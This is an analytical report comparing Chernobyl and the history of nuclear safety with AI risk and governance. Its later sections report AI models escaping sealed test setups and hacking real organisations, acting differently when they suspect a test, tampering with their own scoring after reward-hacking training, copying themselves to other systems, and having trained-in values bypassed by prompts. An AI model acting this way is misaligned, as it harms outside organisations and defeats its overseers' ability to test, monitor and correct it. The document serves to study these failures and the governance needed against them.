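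They support this with accident rates, but they misstate the units. They put the chance of a major accident in the world's whole fleet, over 20 to 25 years, at 1 in 100,000 according to earlier estimates and about 1 in 5,000 according to the record of four melted reactors. A fleet with a 1 in 5,000 chance every 25 years would have an accident about once in 125,000 years. The figure makes sense only as a chance per reactor per year. For 440 reactors, that gives

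440 × 1/5,000 ≈ 0.09 meltdowns a year,

or one every 11 years. Fukushima's three meltdowns had a single cause, and counting them as one accident halves the rate to one every 23 years. This is close to the one in 20 years that the chapter also gives. The corrected figures still support the argument that official estimates were too low, although past rates include an RBMK design that engineers have since repaired.

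The chapter also mentions none of the warnings about the RBMK, a more surprising weakness in a book about early warnings. In one sentence, it attributes the explosion to a misconceived experiment and a positive void coefficient. Its case for precaution therefore rests on accidents that nobody imagined, but Soviet specialists had imagined much of this one. Gee distinguishes precaution, which means acting while a hazard is still uncertain, from preventing a known harm. By 1984 the RBMK was somewhere between the two, because NIKIET accepted that the rods could add reactivity and only the size of the effect in a well-used core was uncertain.

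### Counting false alarms

Every hazard covered in the 2001 volume turned out to be real. Cambridge Network's *Perils of precaution* commented that the deaths from BSE, or mad cow disease, were avoidable "with the benefit of hindsight". A fair test of precaution also has to count the cases where governments acted against a danger that did not exist.

For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* searched the literature and drew on expert interviews to find cases where critics said regulators had overreacted. Of the 88 cases found, it accepted four as false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and restrictions connected with saccharin, irradiated food and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. The swine flu campaign caused some deaths, while the harm from the others was mainly economic. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false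 alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent precaution.

The number is low largely because of how Hansen and Tickner counted. They called a case a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. The evidence was still unsettled for another third, including mobile phones and cancer, so they did not count those as false alarms. If all of those proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to about 33, or more than a third of the total.

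The rule also leaves out scares that did not lead to regulation, such as the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That claim did harm by discouraging parents from vaccinating their children. The 88 cases came from critics' complaints, and the project's editors chose its hazards for their lessons, so neither list shows what share of all warnings is correct. Officials who receive many warnings need to know that share.

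Precaution can also cause harm when the danger is real. After Fukushima, Japan shut down its nuclear plants and burned more fossil fuel, which raised the price of electricity. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that people then used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident did. Hansen and Tickner would probably class this case as a trade-off between two risks, a category their count of false alarms also excludes.

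Delay has costs too. Gee notes that it took more than 40 years to turn knowledge about smoking and lung cancer into public protection.

### What analogies do in a policy debate

Nanotechnology has attracted so many comparisons that scholars have used it to study how analogies work. In *The Power of Analogies for Imagining and Governing Emerging Technologies*, Schwarz-Plaschg (2018) argues that analogies help people explore an unfamiliar technology, but that people also choose them to win arguments.

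Carbon nanotubes are thin fibres that resemble those of asbestos, so scientists asked whether they might also damage the lungs. They had no evidence of this at first, but the comparison gave them a hypothesis to test and helped them win funding for safety research. It also led people to focus on toxicity and pay less attention to who would benefit from nanotechnology or what kind of innovation society wanted.

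Supporters of nanotechnology used analogies to recruit allies. In 2000, a founding report for the American government's nanotechnology programme predicted that the field could matter at least as much as microelectronics, medical imaging, computer-aided engineering and man-made polymers combined. The comparison helped justify public funding for work that had yet to produce most of its results.

People compared the politics of nanotechnology with those of GM crops. In 2003 the chemist Vicki Colvin told Congress that nanotechnology had a considerable "wow index", as McCray (2013) recounts in *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 2*. The fear was that admiration would turn to disgust, as it supposedly had with GM food. European officials concluded that they should consult the public early to avoid another backlash. Schwarz-Plaschg found that ordinary citizens discussing nanotechnology tended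 to see the campaign against GM food as a success, because it showed that people could resist powerful companies.

The comparison overstated the chance of a similar backlash and encouraged a mistaken idea of why governments should consult the public. If the aim is only to prevent opposition, officials have little reason to change their plans when people raise good objections. The comparison was also historically wrong. *Nanophobia-phobia* (2006) reports the scholar Arie Rip's objection that genetic engineering had critics from the start, in the 1970s, so there was no early period of simple admiration.

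People also switch analogies when one does not suit them. At a public discussion in Vienna in 2012, the moderator asked whether excitement about nanotechnology was like the early fascination with radioactivity. A politician rejected the comparison, and an industry representative called it misleading. A consumer advocate preferred a comparison with asbestos, which doctors had linked to lung disease around 1900 but which was not banned until 1990. A student then raised thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. The politician called this "a great example", because regulators had learned so much from it.

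Schwarz-Plaschg thinks analogies persuade when they come from trusted people and draw on events that the audience already interprets in a shared way. Disasters with worldwide news coverage therefore make especially useful analogies. This helps explain why people so often compare other dangers to Chernobyl, but Chernobyl's fame isn't evidence that those dangers resemble it.

### A test for comparisons

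An analogy suggests that what happened in one case could happen in another, which is likely only if the same cause is at work in both. Anyone making the comparison should therefore name that cause, state the differences that could change the result, and look for cases where the cause was present but the result did not follow.

| Comparison | Shared mechanism | Important difference | Counterexample |
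|---|---|---|---|
| The Wuhan outbreak and Chernobyl | An exposed cover-up costs rulers their authority | Soviet power was already weakening | China's party survived the SARS cover-up |
| Carbon nanotubes and asbestos | Thin fibres lodge in the lungs | Much of nanotechnology involves no such fibres | Glass wool is also fibrous but much less dangerous |
| Nanotechnology and GM crops | People reject risks that seem to benefit only producers | Many nanotechnology products are not food | Mobile phones spread despite fears about their safety |

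The asbestos comparison is the strongest because toxicologists can test its mechanism, and its counterexample gives them reason to study which properties make a fibre harmful. The prediction about China is the weakest because its counterexample came from the same country and party.

Leaded petrol is a better match for Chernobyl's ignored warnings than nanotechnology or the coronavirus. Gee describes how senior public health scientists warned about it in 1925, and how the industry then kept a virtual monopoly on research into its effects until the 1970s. In both cases, the people responsible for a product also controlled the evidence about its dangers. Lead poisoned people over decades, so regulators had many chances to correct the mistake, while the RBMK's designers had none once the rods started to move. A conflict of interest makes inaction more likely but does not guarantee it. Johnson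 & Johnson, for example, stopped using ozone-damaging gases in its aerosols in 1977, eight years before scientists discovered the ozone hole.

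## What do people mean by an "AI Chernobyl", and do they have the accident right?

People have compared AI with Chernobyl since at least 2023, but to make different points. Some mean a disaster that would frighten governments into regulating AI. Others mean that AI companies ignore warnings as the Soviet nuclear industry did, that these companies take even less care than was taken at Chernobyl, or that engineers should build safety into AI instead of adding it afterwards. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest.

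People who make the comparison also disagree about how bad an "AI Chernobyl" would be. Those who expect it to bring regulation mean a smaller disaster that the world survives and learns from, while most of the others mean the catastrophe itself.

### A disaster that makes governments act

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, often repeats a remark that the head of an AI company made to him in private. At a summit in Delhi in early 2026, Russell said this executive found the likely outcomes so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*).

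Russell explained the executive's reasoning more fully in a later podcast, which Gardels quotes in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. The executive saw a choice between two disasters. He did not expect governments to intervene effectively before a disaster of that size, and if they still stayed out, he expected a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later.

Russell said companies keep going because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. If one company held back its next system until it could control it, its investors would replace the chief executive and its rivals would carry on. According to Russell, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they wanted to stop, but only if everyone else did.

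Reporters have tended to attribute the executive's view to Russell himself. NDTV wrote that Russell thought only a disaster on Chernobyl's scale could jolt world leaders into action, and Gardels ended by hoping Russell was wrong. But in Delhi Russell asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk without waiting for a disaster. In a June column for The Guardian, summarised in AInauten News' *Will it take a ‘Chernobyl-scale disaster’ for us to regulate AI?* (2026), he argued that governments should license the most advanced AI before companies deploy it, with minimum safety standards, outside checks, and hard limits on systems that can help attack infrastructure. He would have had little reason to write the column if he thought only a disaster could make governments act.

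The remark is weak evidence about how governments behave, because it comes from one unnamed person and was relayed by a scientist who campaigns for regulation. Events in 2026 also count somewhat against it. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their enclosures and hacked other systems. President Trump then signed an executive order asking companies to give the government oversight of new models before release, according to WIRED's podcast *Uncanny Valley*. The hacks were far smaller than Chernobyl, yet they still got a response. But a request for oversight is much weaker than licensing, so the executive may still be right about stronger measures.

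*AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, from his 3 November interview with The Guardian: "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". He imagined an AI-powered attack on the electricity supply, though not necessarily a nuclear accident. AI systems, acting alone or directed by people, would cut power for a long time or bring down the world's financial system. He thought the world could recover and that its leaders would then pay attention.

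This forecast is more useful than most because it has a deadline, the end of 2027, and describes a recognisable event. Hinton did not say how large a power cut would count, so people may still argue over whether he was right. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Hinton wants to slow AI down now and sees a "significant chance" that it could exterminate humanity.

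Chernobyl made governments act quickly. Soviet engineers announced repairs to the other RBMK reactors within six weeks, and governments negotiated two treaties within five months. But the Soviet government did the most, and it owned the reactor. Its ministries had designed, built, run and inspected it, so the accident did not persuade a state to start regulating private companies, which is what the executive hopes for. Governments elsewhere took until 1994 to agree on a Convention on Nuclear Safety, which has no penalties. Even a frightened government may regulate badly, depending partly on whose proposals are ready.

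"Chernobyl-scale" is also imprecise. About 30 people died within four months, projections of later cancer deaths range from 4,000 to 40,000, and more than 300,000 people lost their homes. A policymaker preparing for a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster would need to know which of these numbers the speaker had in mind.

### Warning shots and precursors

In debates about AI, a "warning shot" is a harmful event, short of the worst case, that makes people take a risk seriously, like the one Hinton imagines. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the term in his newsletter in 2026 to introduce a statement by some 1,337 employees of AI companies, including chief scientists and founders. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

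A precursor exposes the weakness behind a later accident, whether or not anyone learns from it, whereas an event is a warning shot only if people respond. Some events in the nuclear industry's history were one but not the other.

| Event | Did it expose the weakness behind a later accident? | Did people respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Leningrad, 1975 | Yes, several of those behind Chernobyl | Slightly, and in secret |
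| Davis-Besse, 1977 | Yes, the stuck valve and the operators' mistake at Three Mile Island | Not in time |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Not the RBMK's physical faults, but a similar neglect of operating experience | Yes in the United States, hardly at all in the Soviet Union |
| AI agents hacking other systems, 2026 | Unknown | Yes, with an executive order |

If criminals caused Hinton's blackout with an AI system that did exactly what they told it to, the blackout would be a warning shot for misuse but not a precursor of anything worse. Governments might respond by protecting power stations and restricting access to the most capable models. Those measures would be sensible, but they would do little about an AI that pursued its own aims, which is the danger Hinton fears most.

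The opposite failure, in which an accident happens and other operators don't learn why, is at least as likely. After the channel burst at Leningrad, officials blamed a manufacturing defect, and most of the people running other RBMKs never learned the real causes. Engineers can learn what to repair from an incident only if someone finds its cause and tells the people who run similar systems.

### The "Chernobyl moment" of July 2026

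In July 2026 news sites reported that American and Chinese researchers were warning of a Chernobyl moment for AI. A Polish report published on 3 July, Spider's Web's *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026), opened with experts from both countries making the comparison at a large conference organised by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its source was a WIRED article by Will Knight, who had attended the conference.

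The phrase came from Stephen Casper, an American computer scientist at MIT who took part remotely. He told Knight that almost everyone in AI could agree that "it doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". Spider's Web credited him further down and noted that he hadn't specified what sort of event he meant, but took it to mean both a disaster and a lasting loss of public trust in the technology.

On WIRED's podcast, Knight guessed that an AI Chernobyl would be a financial crash caused by automated trading, or a major international incident set off by an AI agent's hacking. Chinese researchers had raised the trading example with him. He also described a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai who had found that AI models, with a little nudging, would copy themselves to other systems and look for resources there. Researchers in the two countries share many of the same worries, but Casper made the comparison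 to Chernobyl.

The executive in Russell's account saw a Chernobyl as the least bad way to get regulation, while Casper thought the field could do without one. Among the meanings people give the phrase, a loss of trust has some of the firmest historical support. After the accident, public opinion turned against nuclear power even in Finland and Italy, which had no RBMK reactors.

### Organisations that ignore warnings

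In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, divide the dangers into malicious use, a race between developers, accidents within organisations, and AI systems that escape control. In discussing organisations, they cite Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to show that disasters can happen even when there is little competition. They describe Chernobyl as a state-run project "without the pressures of international competition", where an inadequately prepared night shift mishandled a safety test.

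Saarinen's *Invisible Risk* (2026), a paper for the information management conference CONF-IRM, gives almost the opposite account of the pressures. It lists political pressure among the causes of Chernobyl, alongside design flaws, overconfident operators and organisational culture. Saarinen also thinks the early nuclear industry and today's AI industry share several features, including suppressed warnings, weak early regulation and geopolitical rivalry that speeds up development.

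The evidence favours Saarinen on this point. RBMK plants were under constant pressure to produce electricity, which had shaped the design of their emergency shutdown and the incentives most plants gave their staff. Hendrycks and his co-authors are right if they mean a commercial race, because no rival company was competing with Chernobyl.

The test's delay into the night shift is evidence of this pressure. Hendrycks and his co-authors attribute the accident partly to a badly prepared night crew. That crew was running the test because it had been postponed from the day shift when the Kiev grid needed electricity.

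Their argument still works if they draw a different lesson from Chernobyl. They wanted to show that ending the race between AI companies would not by itself make AI safe. Chernobyl supports this because a state monopoly put production first even without a commercial rival. It does not show that such accidents happen without outside pressure, and anyone who took it to show that would overlook the demands a government or customer can make of a single developer.

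Saarinen's own list needs some correction. The authorities did suppress the truth about Leningrad, but NIKIET, the RBMK's designer, told the heads of the RBMK plants about the control rods' fault in 1984, and that warning had no effect even though nobody suppressed it. It is also doubtful that overconfidence set these operators apart, since psychologists who had studied them found an ordinary group. Saarinen also argues that organisations like these produce catastrophes and that such failures are therefore not accidental. This is right about the RBMK's uncorrected faults, but the same institutions were responsible for the fourteen other RBMKs operating in April 1986, and none of those exploded. Weak organisations made a disaster more likely but did not determine when or where it would happen.

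He recommends independent oversight, compulsory incident reporting, and organisations that take unusual care to prevent failure. The first two address clear gaps in the Soviet system, which had no independent regulator and kept the causes of the Leningrad accident from other plants.

Some writers apply the lesson only to authoritarian organisations. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes Chernobyl to a flawed design and operators' mistakes, but also lists "authoritarian crisis bungling" among the reasons for the release of radiation. That confuses two stages of the disaster. The authorities' slow response left people drinking contaminated milk, which caused many of the thyroid cancers, but the explosion had already broken the reactor open. Before the explosion, the problem was that designers could overrule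 or ignore everyone else. The owners of Three Mile Island and Fukushima, both in democracies, also failed to act on warnings.

Akhil Bhardwaj, a management scholar, draws a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear industry in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Live Science, October 2026). He calls AI companies "hostages of one another" because if one of them deploys a dangerous model, others may feel free or even compelled to do the same, and the whole industry may lose its credibility. The phrase resembles the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, which describes how American nuclear companies began inspecting one another after Three Mile Island. Bhardwaj thinks AI companies could take similar action before governments make them.

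Self-regulation has a mixed record in nuclear power. American companies inspected one another, while an independent government agency could still shut their plants down. In the Soviet Union, NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute approved the safety reports for their own reactor, and no outsider could force them to fix it. Both countries relied on industry experts to judge safety, but the American inspectors had a reason to be strict because their own companies would suffer if another company's plant had an accident.

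### Below Chernobyl's standard

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about the dangers of AI for over twenty years, thinks the comparison is too kind to AI companies. In a thread on X in January 2025, he argued that they had not reached even Chernobyl's standard of safety, because Chernobyl had written safety rules, although its operators ignored them.

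This relies on the 1986 account of the accident. In its 1992 report, INSAG-7, the IAEA's safety group withdrew or softened most of the charges that the staff had broken rules. The staff did break the most important limit, the minimum operating reactivity margin (ORM), but nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

The rules did not set a high standard either. A reactor with exactly the required 15 rods could barely reduce its power in the first six seconds of a shutdown. If Chernobyl's real standard was this low, falling below it would be an even more serious failing than Yudkowsky suggested, and he would need more evidence that AI companies had done so. Pointing out that Chernobyl had written rules would not be enough, because several leading AI companies have published safety policies since 2023.

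He has a stronger case when he compares how well engineers understand the two technologies. Soviet physicists had an exact theory of the chain reaction, had measured the RBMK's void coefficient since 1973, and by 1983 had described in writing how a shutdown could add reactivity. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that AI companies grow their systems through training and understand the results far less well than nuclear engineers understand a reactor.

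The book treats reactors as an example of an especially hard kind of engineering problem. The process inside a reactor can move faster than people can respond, it amplifies itself, and the margin between useful operation and an explosion is narrow. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI smarter than people would present the same difficulties, but that engineers would understand them less well and might not get a second chance to correct them.

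They are right about how narrow the margin is, since operators depend on the 0.65 per cent of neutrons that arrive late to control the reactor. The table shows how quickly power would double in a reactor fuelled with uranium-235 if each prompt neutron lasted a thousandth of a second and heat and steam had no effect on reactivity. The times come from the standard equation for delayed neutrons.

| Reactivity | Excess neutrons per generation | Time for power to double |
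|---|---|---|
| 0.1 β | 0.065 per cent | About 70 seconds |
| 0.5 β | 0.33 per cent | About 4.5 seconds |
| 1 β | 0.65 per cent | About 0.6 seconds |
| 2 β | 1.3 per cent | About 0.1 seconds |

A change of little more than 1 per cent turns a reactor that an operator can control by hand into one that doubles its power ten times in a second. The RBMK's control rods took 18 seconds to insert.

But every power reactor that runs on uranium has a margin about this narrow, and hundreds of them have operated for decades without exploding. In most, a rise in power lowers reactivity, so the chain reaction slows without anyone intervening. In unit 4, steam raised reactivity, and the shutdown system made matters worse. Speed and narrow margins made those faults deadly, but they do not by themselves make a technology unmanageable.

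The argument from reactors to AI therefore depends heavily on feedback. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, engineers would want to know what might slow that process as it speeds up, how they could stop it, and how long stopping it would take. Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to say that reactor engineers can answer such questions about reactors much more precisely than AI engineers can about AI.

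They also have a point about second chances. Engineers could still repair the other RBMKs after unit 4 exploded, but nobody would be left to make repairs after the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. They and the executive Russell quoted agree that an event the world could study afterwards, as it studied Chernobyl, would be a much better outcome.

### Safety built in from the start

In *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), the engineers and computer scientists Aydin, Cyron and colleagues use Chernobyl to argue for a different way of training AI. Most language models first learn, in pre-training, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Developers then adjust the model's behaviour, for instance by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of its answers. Aydin and colleagues compare this second stage to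 "putting lipstick on a pig". The model has already acquired most of its skills and patterns of reasoning, so users can often get around the values added later with a cleverly written prompt.

They propose rewriting the training text so that a model learns values and skills together from the start. The text would present everything as the experience of a single "I". For example, the model would read an account by someone who had sat down to read *Moby Dick* that day, rather than the novel alone. It would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also taught it to look after the forest. Simple lessons about honesty would come before difficult cases in medicine or law. They hope this would entangle the values with everything else the model knew, making them hard to remove.

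An existing AI model would do the rewriting, because the collection is far too large for people to rewrite. Aydin and colleagues accept that this model has only the superficial values they criticise, but expect it to behave well while nobody is trying to manipulate it. The new model would then absorb those values more deeply, including any mistakes in them. The paper proposes this method but does not test whether it would make a model harder to misuse.

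The paper closes with a short history of nuclear power. In its account, the first reactors had inherent weaknesses because engineers concentrated on getting energy from fission at all. They added safety devices to control these weaknesses, but Chernobyl showed that such devices can fail in exceptional conditions. Disasters like it then led to "massive research on reactor architectures that were safe by design". The paper concludes that AI developers should not wait for their own "Chernobyl moment" before doing similar research.

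The central point about the RBMK is sound. The history offers a stronger example than the one in the paper, because the emergency shutdown could add reactivity to the core it was supposed to stop.

The chronology is less accurate. The RBMK was not one of the first reactors, and its weaknesses were not the result of early ignorance about reactor safety. Soviet planners chose it for Chernobyl in 1969, when they also had a pressurised-water design, largely because factories could supply the equipment. Research into safer designs had also begun decades before Chernobyl, without a disaster to prompt it. In 1956 physicists at the American company General Atomic began designing a reactor that would stay safe even if someone suddenly pulled out its control rods. The first of these, called TRIGA, started up in 1958, with fuel that lowers reactivity as soon as it gets hot. On 3 April 1986, about three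 weeks before the Chernobyl accident, engineers in Idaho cut the electricity to the cooling pumps of an experimental reactor, EBR-II, while it was running at full power with its automatic shutdown disabled. The reactor's power fell by itself and nothing was damaged.

Knowing how to build a safer reactor was therefore not enough. If the same is true of AI, a better training method will help only when companies have a reason to use it. Aydin and colleagues recognise that companies may prefer a neutral model they can adapt to many products, which is part of this problem.

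Engineers used both built-in and added safety measures on the surviving RBMKs, which also counts against a strict choice between the two. They changed the core so that losing all the water would add much less reactivity. It would still add some, so they also installed a separate set of fast shutdown rods. By the strictest standard, these reactors still combine an unsafe design with external safety devices, yet none has had a similar accident since. Aydin and colleagues themselves say their method may not be sufficient alone and could serve as an extra layer alongside existing ones.

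Built-in safety can also wear away. The RBMK's void coefficient was slightly negative in a new core and became strongly positive with use, although nobody had altered the design. A model's values might change in a similar way. The paper cites research in which developers accidentally misaligned models while fine-tuning them for ordinary purposes. Developers who gave a model good values would still have to keep checking that it had them.

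## How far does AI today resemble the Soviet reactor programme?

AI companies in 2026 resemble the RBMK's designers most closely in deciding for themselves whether the systems they build are safe enough to run. They differ most in openness. Soviet officials hid the causes of the Leningrad accident from staff at other plants, while OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, published reports in 2026 on how their own models had misbehaved.

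| Feature | RBMK programme before 1986 | Leading AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Exact theory of the chain reaction, with some important calculations missing | No comparable theory, so companies rely on tests |
| Known faults and repairs | Slow shutdown and faulty rods, both with repairs on paper | Repairs for some causes of misbehaviour, but no general one |
| Speed of failure | Seconds | Varies, and some incidents went unnoticed for months |
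| Where the harm goes | One reactor, though its fallout crossed borders | Any system that a model can reach |
| Ownership | State monopoly under pressure to produce electricity | Rival firms under pressure to keep up |
| Secrecy | Accidents hidden from the public and other plants | Many incidents published, but companies choose the details |
| Regulation | Regulator tied to the authorities that built the plants | New reporting laws, but no licence needed to train a model in the US or EU |

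### Theory and tests

Soviet physicists could measure an RBMK's void coefficient directly, but AI developers have no such number for a model's safety and judge it mainly by how the model behaves in tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than the last one, it means only that the model scored better on tests somebody built.

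A reactor core behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI model may not, because it often suspects that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

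Using tools that inspect a model's internal state, Anthropic linked the model's suspicion that it was being tested to an actual choice in 43 per cent of its test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company gave almost no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

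OpenAI has measured part of this effect. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared what six models did in safety tests and in real use when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and false descriptions of the purpose moved its score in opposite directions.

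Those six models behaved better in practice than their scores suggested. This is reassuring about the models but less so about testing, because a test that underrates one model could overrate the next.

Soviet physicists had not taken measurements that covered the state in which unit 4 exploded, but they knew which calculations were missing, whereas AI developers often do not know which conditions they have failed to test.

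### Known faults, partial repairs

NIKIET proposed a fix for the RBMK's control rods nine years before the explosion. AI developers face one similar fault. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in simulated environments, and a scoring program rewards it for success. Some environments let the model earn the reward by cheating, and it can then learn to cheat in other situations too.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company's staff were producing environments faster than they could review them. In April they stopped all changes for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults.

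To see what those checks were preventing, researchers trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. They then tested it in simulations of that summer's security incidents, where it broke out of its enclosure and attacked other organisations' simulated systems. In other tests it tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training did not go as far, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

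The experiment shows that a lot of cheating in training can make a model dangerous, but not how much of the real trouble came from the smaller amount that got past the checks. Anthropic treats that link as a hypothesis and expects future incidents to have other causes. An engineer who replaced an RBMK's rods could calculate that the positive scram effect was gone, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for an AI model.

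### How fast, and how far?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test system and entered the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Staff had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

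The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't notice it until July. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of that month hadn't noticed anything either. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the wider search that followed. All four cases it covers came from tests built by the same outside partner.

At Chernobyl the alarms sounded within three seconds of the shutdown order, but the control rods needed 18 seconds to go in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company can now stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would be far too slow for a reactor, but more than fast enough for the incidents of 2026 if somebody had been watching. So far the delay in noticing problems has mattered much more for AI than the speed of the shutdown. Stopping a model also does not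 undo what it has already done, such as copying passwords.

Harm from an AI model can also start in many places at once. All RBMKs had the same fault in their rods, but a disaster required one of them to get into a particular state. In one incident that Anthropic found, a model published a harmful piece of software that was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Soviet engineers had to refit each reactor, whereas a company can correct or withdraw a model on its own computers in one step, though it cannot withdraw copies that other people have downloaded.

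### Rivals instead of a monopoly

The Soviet government could order changes to every RBMK, but an AI company can stop only its own work and may fall behind if its rivals carry on. OpenAI made this argument when it proposed industry-wide limits (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a joint pause with staff in September, though rivals might be hard to persuade.

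Competition has also influenced the companies' safety policies. In 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Even so, OpenAI could lower its standards because a rival was careless, a problem the RBMK's designers did not have.

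Even so, AI companies paused some training in 2026 without being ordered to. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for more caution: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level for hacking in the company's policy. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

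By contrast, nobody stopped or restricted any RBMK after NIKIET described the control rod fault in 1984, although the Soviet industry had no competitors who could take its customers.

### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI publicly disclosed an accident in July, and Anthropic then looked for the same weakness in its own systems and found it. Nobody made a similar disclosure to Chernobyl's staff after the Leningrad accident.

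Anthropic also changed its explanation as it learned more. In July it thought the incidents were mostly a failure of the test setup. By the end of August it was also blaming two faults in the models, which explained away signs that the targets were real and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September Anthropic reported that it had altered the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and that the model still attacked.

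The official explanation of Chernobyl shifted in a similar way, from the people running the test to the design of the reactor. That shift took six years and pressure from people outside the design institutes, while Anthropic's took about six weeks. But Anthropic was investigating itself, and outsiders saw only the evidence it chose to release.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

AI researchers have compared their field with nuclear technology often enough for somebody to review the results. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched research databases and the web for work in English that drew explicit lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found 43 articles and reports and sorted them by the problem they addressed:

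- how governments first tried to control a powerful new technology
- rivalry and security between states
- international institutions and treaties
- safety regulation within one country

Her review does not discuss Chernobyl, which belongs under the last of these. She discusses only about seven of the 43 works there, and most of the others concern bombs, arms control or the IAEA as an international inspector.

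Researchers generally justified the comparison by the size of the possible harm and by the fact that both technologies have peaceful and military uses. They also listed large differences: software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, progress is very fast, and governments lack the agreement about the danger that they had after Hiroshima.

Hatz's main finding is that a comparison can be useful despite such differences. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, make bold proposals easier to discuss, and show what to avoid. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to one of the works she reviewed, rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

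The works on domestic safety are the most optimistic, and several of their proposals address gaps that existed in the Soviet system. Under these proposals, developers would prove their systems safe before proceeding, one outside body would have clear authority to audit them, and companies would decide in advance which events they must report.

Her defence of the analogy has two limits. She included only works that drew lessons from nuclear history, and left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely. Her sample therefore consists mostly of works by people who found the comparison useful, and it can't show how often the comparison misleads. The argument from differences is also weaker than it looks, because the nuclear case only suggests what to check. If inspectors can count uranium but not software, we know this from studying software.

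### The case against AI analogies

Critics object that analogies are only illustrations, but people treat them as evidence. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) discusses the claim that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which stitches words together according to probability. This accurately describes how developers train a model, by rewarding it for predicting text. But it doesn't describe what the trained model can do, and most people who have used one can see that it does more than repeat.

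The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* objects to comparing AI with nuclear war, because the comparison encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race dangerous. It prefers a comparison with nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through the world's systems in complicated and uncertain ways. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that the usual comparison with disease makes AI look better governed than it is, because countries have mandatory standards for reporting diseases to well-known bodies.

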